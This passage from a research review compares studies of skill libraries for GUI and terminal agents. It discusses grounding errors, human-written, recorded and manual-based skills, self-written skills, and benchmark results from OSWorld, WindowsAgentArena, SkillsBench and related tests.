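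The agent without skills also did worse than might be expected in two programs. It scored 52.0% in Writer and 62.3% in Thunderbird, while Hu and colleagues list reference scores of 69% and 80%, which match published results for EvoCUA-32B working alone. Even with skills, the agent stayed below both reference scores. Hu and colleagues warn that the set-ups differ, but part of the library's benefit may have come from compensating for a weakness in this particular combination of models.

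### A transparent background: two successes in 35 rounds

Hu and colleagues examined the GIMP library in detail. By the last round it held 27 skills, about one per task, and the agent had retrieved at least one skill in 82.4% of its attempts. In 43.3% of retrievals, the skill came from a different task, so tasks within GIMP did share skills. That share would have been about 96% if the agent had picked skills at random, so it was clearly good at finding skills that came from the task at hand. We can't tell whether the shared skills helped, because the records include the text the agent retrieved but not whether it followed that text.

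Heavy use did not mean a large gain, either. GIMP had the smallest later difference of the four programs. In one GIMP task, the agent had to make an image's background transparent, and it succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds (5.7%). Kimi K2.5 wrote three skills for this task, for selecting a plain background, removing it and adding an alpha channel. It repeatedly revised the alpha channel skill, with no visible effect on the task.

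An alpha channel is the part of an image that stores transparency. According to GIMP's *Add Alpha Channel* manual page, the background layer of a single-layer image doesn't have one, so the user has to add it through the Layer menu and its Transparency submenu. Without it, deleting the background leaves a solid colour. A text skill for the whole job might read:

```
1. Open Layer > Transparency and choose "Add Alpha Channel".
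2. Choose the tool that selects areas by colour.
3. Click the background and press Delete.
4. Export the image as a PNG file.
```

The instructions are easy enough to write, but the agent still has to open the right submenu, recognise a small tool icon and click a part of the image that belongs to the background. If it reads step 1 correctly but clicks the menu entry below the right one, Kimi K2.5 receives a failed attempt and may add more detail to step 1, although the step was already right. The click can then miss again in the next round.

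Hu and colleagues call this pattern "revision churn". They think the models that choose and place the actions may be the cause, but they did not establish which one failed.

### Why better text can't move a click

Small changes to a screenshot can make grounding unstable. *MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a grounding model, GTA1-7B, on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small elements on high-resolution screens, before and after adding a 28-pixel border to every screenshot. With the border, 7.3% of all predictions changed from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. The predicted position moved by 193 pixels on average, much more than the width of a typical button. Predictions were less stable for small targets and large screenshots.

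MVP reduces the instability by asking the model for the position several times, each with a different crop of the screenshot. Correct answers tend to cluster while wrong ones scatter, so MVP takes the centre of the largest cluster. This raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7%, and the best model tested reached 74.0%.

If a task needs five clicks on targets that difficult, and each lands 74% of the time, the agent would succeed about 22% of the time (0.74⁵) even with perfect instructions, assuming it can't correct a miss. Most controls in GIMP must be easier than this, since the agent scored around 80% there. But when a task depends on hard targets, click accuracy can limit the success rate even if a text skill gets every decision right.

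*UI-Evol* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on OSWorld, where knowledge that was 90% correct led to successful execution only 41% of the time.

Text can still help the agent avoid a difficult control. The GIMP manual gives a second route to the same command, through a pop-up menu in the list of layers, and a skill could recommend that route instead. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSkill-GUI, a system for phones and desktops that keeps such alternatives in a separate file. Each skill has one file for the plan, one for other ways to find an element, and one for surprises such as pop-ups. After a failure, the model edits the file that seems to be at fault.

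| What went wrong | Failures repaired by editing the skill |
| --- | --- |
| The plan | 16 of 23 |
| Finding an element | 6 of 12 |
| No response to a surprise | 1 of 4 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation. Edits fixed wrong plans most often, and half of the grounding failures went away once the agent had another way to find the element. People also checked 143 of the model's judgments about failed tasks and found 28 incorrect. An edit based on an incorrect judgment probably won't help.

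### Practising for the test

The biggest limitation of Hu and colleagues' results is that they tested the agent on the same tasks it learned from. By the last round in Thunderbird, the agent had already seen each task, along with its official score, 39 times. This is a fair test of whether practice helps, but it gives little evidence about new tasks in Thunderbird and none about a different email program. Hu and colleagues list new tasks and repeated runs among their priorities for further work.

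Repeated runs matter because an unchanged agent's score can vary. On OSWorld's 24 operating system tasks, EvoSkill-GUI solved 16 in one run and 19 in each of two reruns, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

The agent, EvoCUA-32B, was also fairly weak by late-2026 standards, scoring 56.7% on OSWorld overall. The break-even calculation suggests that a stronger model would gain less from the same text.

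In *GUI-WEdit and GUI-SkillEvo*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026) fitted skills even more closely to the test. They refined text skills for a small model with 2 billion parameters, using feedback from OSWorld's public tasks, and the model's OSWorld score rose from 37.7% to 45.5%. But their program gives the agent a skill only if the user's instruction is identical to a stored one. If the user rewords the request, the agent gets no skills, so the library can't help with a new task even in a familiar program.

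EvoSkill-GUI had a better test of new tasks. Chen and colleagues built its library from 87 phone tasks and tested it on 30 others, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It solved 22, and the same model without skills solved 12. For 14 of the 30 tasks, EvoSkill-GUI found no suitable skill and wrote a new one on the spot. It solved five more of these than the model without skills, and five more of the 16 tasks for which it found a skill. Half of the improvement therefore came from planning and revising during the new task, without help from the stored library. The test set held out tasks, not whole apps, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar apps.

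### Training interactions into the model

If the weak point is the click itself, another option is to train the model to click better. Wan and colleagues did this in a limited way for a second model, which has 4 billion parameters. They changed 0.5% of its parameters, aiming to correct particular mistakes without affecting successful behaviour. Its score rose from 43.4% to 48.0%, with 38 tasks improving and 20 getting worse. The feedback again came from OSWorld's own tasks.

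In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained on one set of websites and tested on others. They built MiniWeb, a collection of 65 artificial but working websites, including shops, banks and a map service. Its 369 tasks combine 37 basic interactions, such as filtering with a slider, uploading a file or filling in a form. Most of these interactions take several clicks or keystrokes, so they are about as long as ASI's functions. MiniWeb checks each interaction separately, which shows where in a task an agent failed.

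Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and all of them did worst at dragging. On average, they succeeded in 12.4% of the cases that called for dragging a slider or drawing a signature, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest kind of interaction, which includes uploading files. The best two agents each succeeded in 4 of 17 dragging cases (24%).

In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or just after it. An agent usually plans the whole drag from one screenshot and sees the new value only after letting go. When agents set a slider exactly, they had often used the arrow keys or typed the number instead of dragging.

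Models trained specifically for web and computer use did worse at dragging than general ones (9.0% against 18.0%), although one of them had no drag action. The gap may come from their training tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues sorted the steps of 15,727 tasks from four web benchmarks, and only 0.3% could involve a drag. A skill library built from such tasks would also have few examples of dragging.

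### What the training gained

To produce training data, a language model first turned human demonstrations of each interaction into a general guide with preconditions, steps and common mistakes. The guide was much like a text skill, but was used only to help another model write small scripts that carried out the interaction on MiniWeb's sites. The system kept a trajectory only if the website's own records showed the intended change and showed that it hadn't been there beforehand. Pham-Dinh and colleagues collected 3,128 trajectories this way, for about $125, and used them to train Qwen3.5-4B.

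On 103 single-interaction tasks from 13 websites not used in training, the success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. This large improvement did not carry over to complete tasks. The next table compares the model working alone with a setup in which an untrained copy plans the task and gives the model one step at a time.

| Test | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | With planner, untrained | With planner, trained |
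| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New MiniWeb sites (62 tasks) | 38.7% | 39.2% | 45.2% | 58.1% |
| WebArena-Lite (154) | 27.1% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 36.4% |
| WebVoyager (536) | 45.5% | 32.8% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web (280) | 17.9% | 8.6% | 21.8% | 33.9% |

Without a planner, training left the score on new MiniWeb sites unchanged and lowered it on the other three benchmarks. The model had been trained on short episodes and tended to stop after a few steps. On WebArena-Lite, a selection of WebArena tasks, its typical attempt shrank from 40 steps to 8. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tried training it without the final step of each episode, which fixed the early stopping but didn't raise the scores. The model also needed guidance on when to use each interaction, which the planner supplied.

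With the planner, the trained model scored 6 to 13 percentage points higher than the untrained one on all four tests, and each difference was statistically significant. Training on a similar number of steps from whole tasks gave gains of 1 to 4 points, none of them significant.

These are among the better results on unfamiliar software, because no trajectory from the test websites was used in training. However, two of MiniWeb's training sites reuse content from WebArena's forum and GitLab sites, and without the forum and GitLab tasks the gain on WebArena-Lite falls to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The same coding agent also built all 65 MiniWeb sites, so the new ones may resemble those used in training. The results on the live websites in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are more convincing, although Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested each version there only once.

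The trained model with its planner was more reliable but slower, making 1.4 to 2 times as many model calls per task as the untrained model alone. Callable skills usually reduce the number of calls. Nobody can correct a single interaction in the trained model, whereas Hu and colleagues' system can do so by editing a text file. However, the trained model doesn't need to find the right skill, and training can improve how it executes a click, which editing a text file can't.

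Dragging remains unsolved. The trained model did better on the single-interaction tasks of this kind, but in 73 of the 74 slider examples in its training data, the script had set the value by clicking on the slider's track, which MiniWeb's sliders accept. The model has had almost no practice with sliders that respond only to dragging.

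## Skills from people and skills that agents write themselves

In Hu and colleagues' system, the model that wrote the skills could learn only from the agent's own attempts, and it kept revising GIMP instructions that may have been right. Someone who knows GIMP could have shown it a method that worked. Three systems from 2026 draw on people for their skills, through engineers, recordings of people at work or software manuals.

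### CUA-Skill: a library built by engineers

*CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that a team at Microsoft built for common Windows programs and websites, including Excel, File Explorer and Chrome. The paper's table lists 478 skills, 29 of which are basic actions such as a single click. Skills average 3.75 primitive actions, and the longest covers 20.

Each skill names a program and an intent, lists the arguments it needs, and has an execution graph that describes how to carry it out. A separate composition graph records which skills can follow one another. One of the developers' examples is a request to open the Excel file `betawacc.xlsx`, rename its first sheet "company analysis" and fill in the column of averages. A path through the composition graph supplies four skills:

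1. Open an existing workbook (`betawacc.xlsx`).
2. Rename a sheet (from "sheet1" to "company analysis").
3. Enter a formula (`AVERAGE(C7:E7)` in cell F7).
4. Copy a formula down a column (from F7 to F10).

The execution graph describes a single skill. Its points are stages of the job, and its arrows are the actions that lead from one stage to the next. To rename a sheet, for example, the program could double-click the sheet's tab or press Alt, H, O and R. Both routes lead to the stage where it types the new name and presses Enter. An arrow can also have a condition, so the program can rule out the double-click route if a dialog box covers the tab. If several routes remain, the program picks one at random, unless the developers have given some of them more weight.

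Many of the skills rely on the keyboard. The published skill for creating a folder takes six actions, all typing or keyboard shortcuts, so the agent can't misclick. When a skill has to click, a grounding model finds the position.

### What the 76.4% and the 57.5% measure

To test the skills, Chen and colleagues had a program follow paths through the composition graph and fill in the arguments, which produced about 200,000 tasks. They ran about 1,000 of these, with GPT-5 as the main judge, and 76.4% succeeded. This figure measures how reliably the skills run, because each task came with its own list of skills in the right order and no agent had to choose anything. OpenAI's Operator did about a quarter as well on the same tasks, but it had to work out the solutions itself.

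WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, tests the whole agent. At each step, a planning model searches the library, picks a skill or a basic action and fills in the arguments. With GPT-5, the agent solved 50.3% of the 153 tasks in a single run and 57.5% when the best of three attempts counted. Agent S3, a competing system using the same model, scored 49.0% and 56.6%. The difference is one or two tasks, though Chen and colleagues describe their lead as large. Humans score 74.5% on the benchmark.

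The comparison with the same models without skills is more informative:

| Model | No skills | With skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34.6% | 50.3% |

The strongest model gained the most percentage points, although Li's survey describes larger gains for weaker models as a recurring pattern. Finding the right skill among hundreds seems to take some reasoning. When Chen and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, it solved only 33.3% of tasks with the library. The Excel results show the same difficulty: every sampled task succeeded when the program had the list of skills, but the agent solved only 6 of the benchmark's 24 Excel tasks on its own.

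The engineers wrote these skills for the programs in the benchmark, so the gain of almost 16 points was measured on software the library covers. Chen and colleagues did not test the agent on programs outside the library.

### Work2Skill: learning from a recording

Few organisations can have engineers write hundreds of skills, but most have employees who know how to do the work. *Work2Skill* (2026) presents a system that records someone using a GUI and turns the recording into a text skill. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer similar recording features to their users. Work2Skill proceeds in three steps:

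1. A recorder films the screen and logs the mouse and keyboard. Where the software allows it, the recorder also saves the accessibility tree.
2. The recorder groups the raw events into actions, such as clicks, drags and keyboard shortcuts, and links each action to a screenshot and a moment in the video. It uses the pointer's position and the timing to look up which element the person clicked. A click at certain coordinates thus becomes a click on a button called "Save".
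3. A language model reads the list of actions and writes the skill. It can look up any image or stretch of video, draft a passage and then return to the recording if something is unclear. Its instructions are to replace specific values with general descriptions, and to keep rules, the order of steps and ways to check the result.

Unlike ASI or WALT, the system doesn't test a skill by running it before use. An automatic check covers only the file's structure and whether the model read the required material. The main safeguard is that the developers kept only recorded demonstrations in which the person completed the task.

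One task was to book a table for ten, handle three fallback restaurants and save two favourites. With instructions that two earlier methods derived from the same recording, GPT-5.5 made the booking but neglected the fallbacks, and scored 55 out of 100. It scored 100 with Work2Skill's version, which warned that some fields might reset when the agent moved between pages and put the final confirmation after the fallback steps.

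The developers recorded about eight and a half hours of demonstrations, 350 in all. The demonstrations cover 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office work and everyday errands, and 286 from OSWorld. The table gives the share of tasks that agents fully solved without and with the skills. For the middle column, the developers changed details of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, such as the destination of a flight, and reused the original skills.

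| Model | MyPCBench, as demonstrated | MyPCBench, details changed | OSWorld, as demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4 → 48.4% | 37.5 → 46.9% | 71.0 → 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2 → 50.0% | 45.3 → 54.7% | 78.0 → 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.4 → 20.3% | 12.5 → 21.9% | 32.2 → 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 → 12.5% | 6.3 → 12.5% | 26.9 → 32.5% |

The demonstrated tasks are an easy test because a person had already shown how to solve each one, so the changed tasks are better evidence. All four models improved on the changed tasks, but by only four to six tasks out of 64. GPT-5.5's gain of 25 points on the demonstrated tasks looks inflated by comparison, because its score there without skills was unusually low. The two earlier methods used the same recordings and raised that score to 37.5%, so more than half of the gain came simply from having a demonstration.

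The skills transferred between models. GPT-5.5 solved 39.1% of the MyPCBench tasks with skills written by the small Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 23.4% without skills and 48.4% with skills it had written itself. Lou and colleagues had found that website tools made by a weaker model could lower a stronger model's score. In this case, a person supplied the procedure, so the weaker model had less opportunity to get it wrong.

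Even the changed tasks used the same applications. Recordings may save an organisation from writing out its procedures, but someone still has to demonstrate each one.

### VisualSkill: manuals, with the pictures left in

*VisualSkill* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) builds one large skill per program from its official manual. It takes the topics from the manual's table of contents and keeps the screenshots. The agent sees a short index and fetches a topic's text and images when it needs them.

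The system then explores the program to fill gaps in the manual, so the finished skill comes partly from people and partly from agents. One model divides the opening window into eight regions, and other models click through each region and take screenshots. Another model reads failed practice attempts and sends explorers to the parts of the interface that the agent misunderstood.

To find out what the images add, Jiang and colleagues made a text-only version of every topic from the same material, replacing the pictures with descriptions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 177 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Tableau. Scores range from 0 to 1 and can include partial credit.

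| Source of the skill | Text only | With images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 0.303 | – |
| Manual | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| Manual and exploration | 0.373 | 0.456 |

These averages give every group of tasks the same weight, even though GIMP has six tasks and one LibreOffice group has 38. Weighted by the number of tasks, the scores are 0.324 without a skill, 0.409 with the full text version and 0.481 with images. The images therefore add about seven points instead of the reported eight.

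The full skill helped in every group, but the manual alone did not. In OpenToonz, an animation program, the manual lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.145 even with images. On average, though, the manual with its images added six points before the agent had explored anything, so documentation can partly prepare an agent for a program it has never used.

Images helped most with unlabeled icons, with menus and dialogs that appear only after a click, and with checking whether an action had worked. In one failed attempt, the text told the agent to click "Save" at the bottom of a dialog, but the agent clicked the title bar and closed the application. Hu and colleagues' system could not fix this kind of error by rewriting text. Images made little difference for short sequences that words describe clearly.

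The agent also has to look at the images. When it had to open each file separately, it viewed 0.8 images per task instead of 7.9 and scored three to four points lower than when the images came with the text. More images can also overload a weaker model. On OSWorld's LibreOffice tasks, the open model Qwen3.5-397B did no better with the illustrated skill than with no skill.

### Skills that agents write in advance

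None of these three studies tests whether an agent could have written equally good skills by itself. The most direct comparison comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 87 terminal tasks in fields such as finance, science and software engineering, each with a program that checks the result. People selected or wrote the accompanying skills, which explain how to handle a type of problem without giving the answer. The benchmark has changed over time, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions.

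Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain depended on how well the model did without skills:

| Success rate without skills | Combinations | Average gain from curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 30% | 7 | 16.4 points |
| 30–40% | 5 | 20.7 points |
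| Above 40% | 6 | 13.4 points |

The earlier break-even calculation suggests that skills should help models of middling ability most. A weak model fails at other parts of the task even with a good skill, and a strong model gets many of the steps right without one. GPT-5's score of 34.6% on WindowsAgentArena without skills falls in the middle range.

Li and colleagues then had three agents write their own skills. Each agent read the task and wrote instructions without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with those instructions.

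| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, and some of those skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and multiplied by a conversion factor of 1,000. In both attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent followed the skill and its answer was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill included an explicit warning against this assumption.

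Bad content does not explain the whole 11-point drop, because with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills in ten of the twelve attempts that Li and colleagues examined. Missing runs may account for up to about three of those points with Gemini CLI and one with Codex. The result is good evidence that models can't write skills on request that help as much as an expert's, but weaker evidence that the skills they write do harm.

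### Skills from the agent's own attempts

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before they had any experience of the task. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, added a condition closer to ASI, in which the agent attempts a task, reads a summary of the attempt with its grade, writes a skill and starts again. The benchmark has 100 tasks, such as analysing logs and processing invoices, and each contains several similar problems. These are the average scores with an agent program called nanobot:

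| Model | No skills | Skill written beforehand | Skill written after one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% |

DeepSeek's collapse is probably weak evidence about skills. The model wrote no skills after its first attempts, so its second attempts should have gone about as well. Instead it scored near zero, which suggests that the procedure broke down. Two similar collapses occurred with another agent program, OpenClaw, also when the model had written no skills.

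Apart from DeepSeek, the differences range from −2.1 to +3.5 points, and Peng and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Such differences mean little, because in a check on four tasks, real skills written beforehand raised the score by 4 points while an empty skill raised it by 20. The instructions around the skill, or chance, can evidently matter more than its content.

The skills also didn't save money. On 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, the agent spent $1.26 without skills, and $3.75 or $4.13 when it also had to write them. Later runs were no cheaper than working without skills, so reusing a skill would never recover the cost of writing it. The agent repeated the same task with the same files, so the test doesn't measure whether its skills would help with a new task.

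A larger store of experience can give better results. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a skill library from past runs on one set of terminal tasks and used it on another, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The system splits each run into subtasks, attributes the outcome to a skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment, and keeps only successful discoveries that look reusable. They compared this library with 10,000 skills selected from public repositories.

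| Model | No skills | Library from past runs | Selected public skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 58.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

Here, skills from the agents' own experience beat the public collection with every model. This is compatible with SkillsBench, where people matched the curated skills to each task, because a large general collection may contain nothing that fits a given task. The strongest model gained only 1.4 points even from the better library.

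### Noticing a skill and following it

A good skill is useless if the agent doesn't open it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, tested this with 79 skills from public sources and 177 tasks on files, code and data. As in Hu and colleagues' system, the agent at first sees only a skill's name and a short description. Han and colleagues compute a score for each attempt:

score = opened × (0.7 × required steps followed + 0.3 × prohibitions respected)

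"Opened" is 1 if the agent read the skill and 0 if it didn't. An agent that opens a skill, follows 60% of its steps and respects 70% of its prohibitions scores 0.63. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest average of the eight models, 0.613. It opened the right skill in 97% of tasks but followed about 61% of the required steps.

Some weaker models had the opposite problem and often didn't open the skill. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of tasks, but when they did, they followed it about as well as the leading models. In Codex, the same two models opened it in 71% and 65% of tasks. Whether an agent opens a skill therefore depends heavily on the program that runs the model. Giving the model the skill's full text from the start helped these weaker models most.

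Agents easily found the right skill when it was the only one, but their success rate fell when the library grew to ten skills, then stayed roughly level up to 30. They rarely picked a wrong skill and more often used none. Han and colleagues also gave agents 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't need the skill. The models that followed skills best tended to be worse at ignoring skills they didn't need.

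Partly following a skill can be worse than ignoring it. Han and colleagues compared 779 attempts in which the agent opened the skill with attempts by the same model at the same task without a library. Agents that scored above roughly 0.5 for following the skill did better than without it, and those that scored lower did worse. An agent that abandons the skill's method halfway can end up with neither the skill's result nor its own.

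### How much of this applies to GUIs

CUA-Skill, Work2Skill and VisualSkill used graphical software in their tests, but SkillsBench, EvoClawBench, Skill-Use and SkillsVote did not. Li and colleagues caution that their own results may not transfer to GUI agents.

The findings on noticing and following skills probably carry over best to GUI agents, because a GUI agent with text skills also chooses them by name and description. It may more often follow a skill only partway, since it can understand every step and still miss a button. In GIMP, Hu and colleagues' agent retrieved skills in most attempts but gained little. One advantage for a GUI agent is that the open program or web address can narrow down the library before the model chooses a skill, as in WebXSkill.

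The size of the gains is less likely to carry over to GUI agents. A correct terminal command usually works, and a failure often produces an error message. A GUI agent can't count on either. But it can correct a wrong instruction about a button by looking at the screen, whereas nothing in the scanned object's data file showed that the unit was wrong.

The poor result for self-written skills in SkillsBench is weak evidence about ASI or SkillWeaver, which learn from finished attempts and test their functions. In tests of WALT, AWM and SkillWeaver on websites, agent-written skills performed much closer to human-made ones, although SkillWeaver's functions did worse than extensive official APIs.

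In all these comparisons, the agent received skills made for the site it was working on. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises research on coding agents for a similar habit of relying almost entirely on evidence from agents that start without memory and receive a hand-picked skill. Its design compares agents with no skill, a hand-picked skill and a free choice from an installed library, each with and without memory of earlier work. The planned tasks are in materials science and biology, so the same comparison is still missing for GUI agents.
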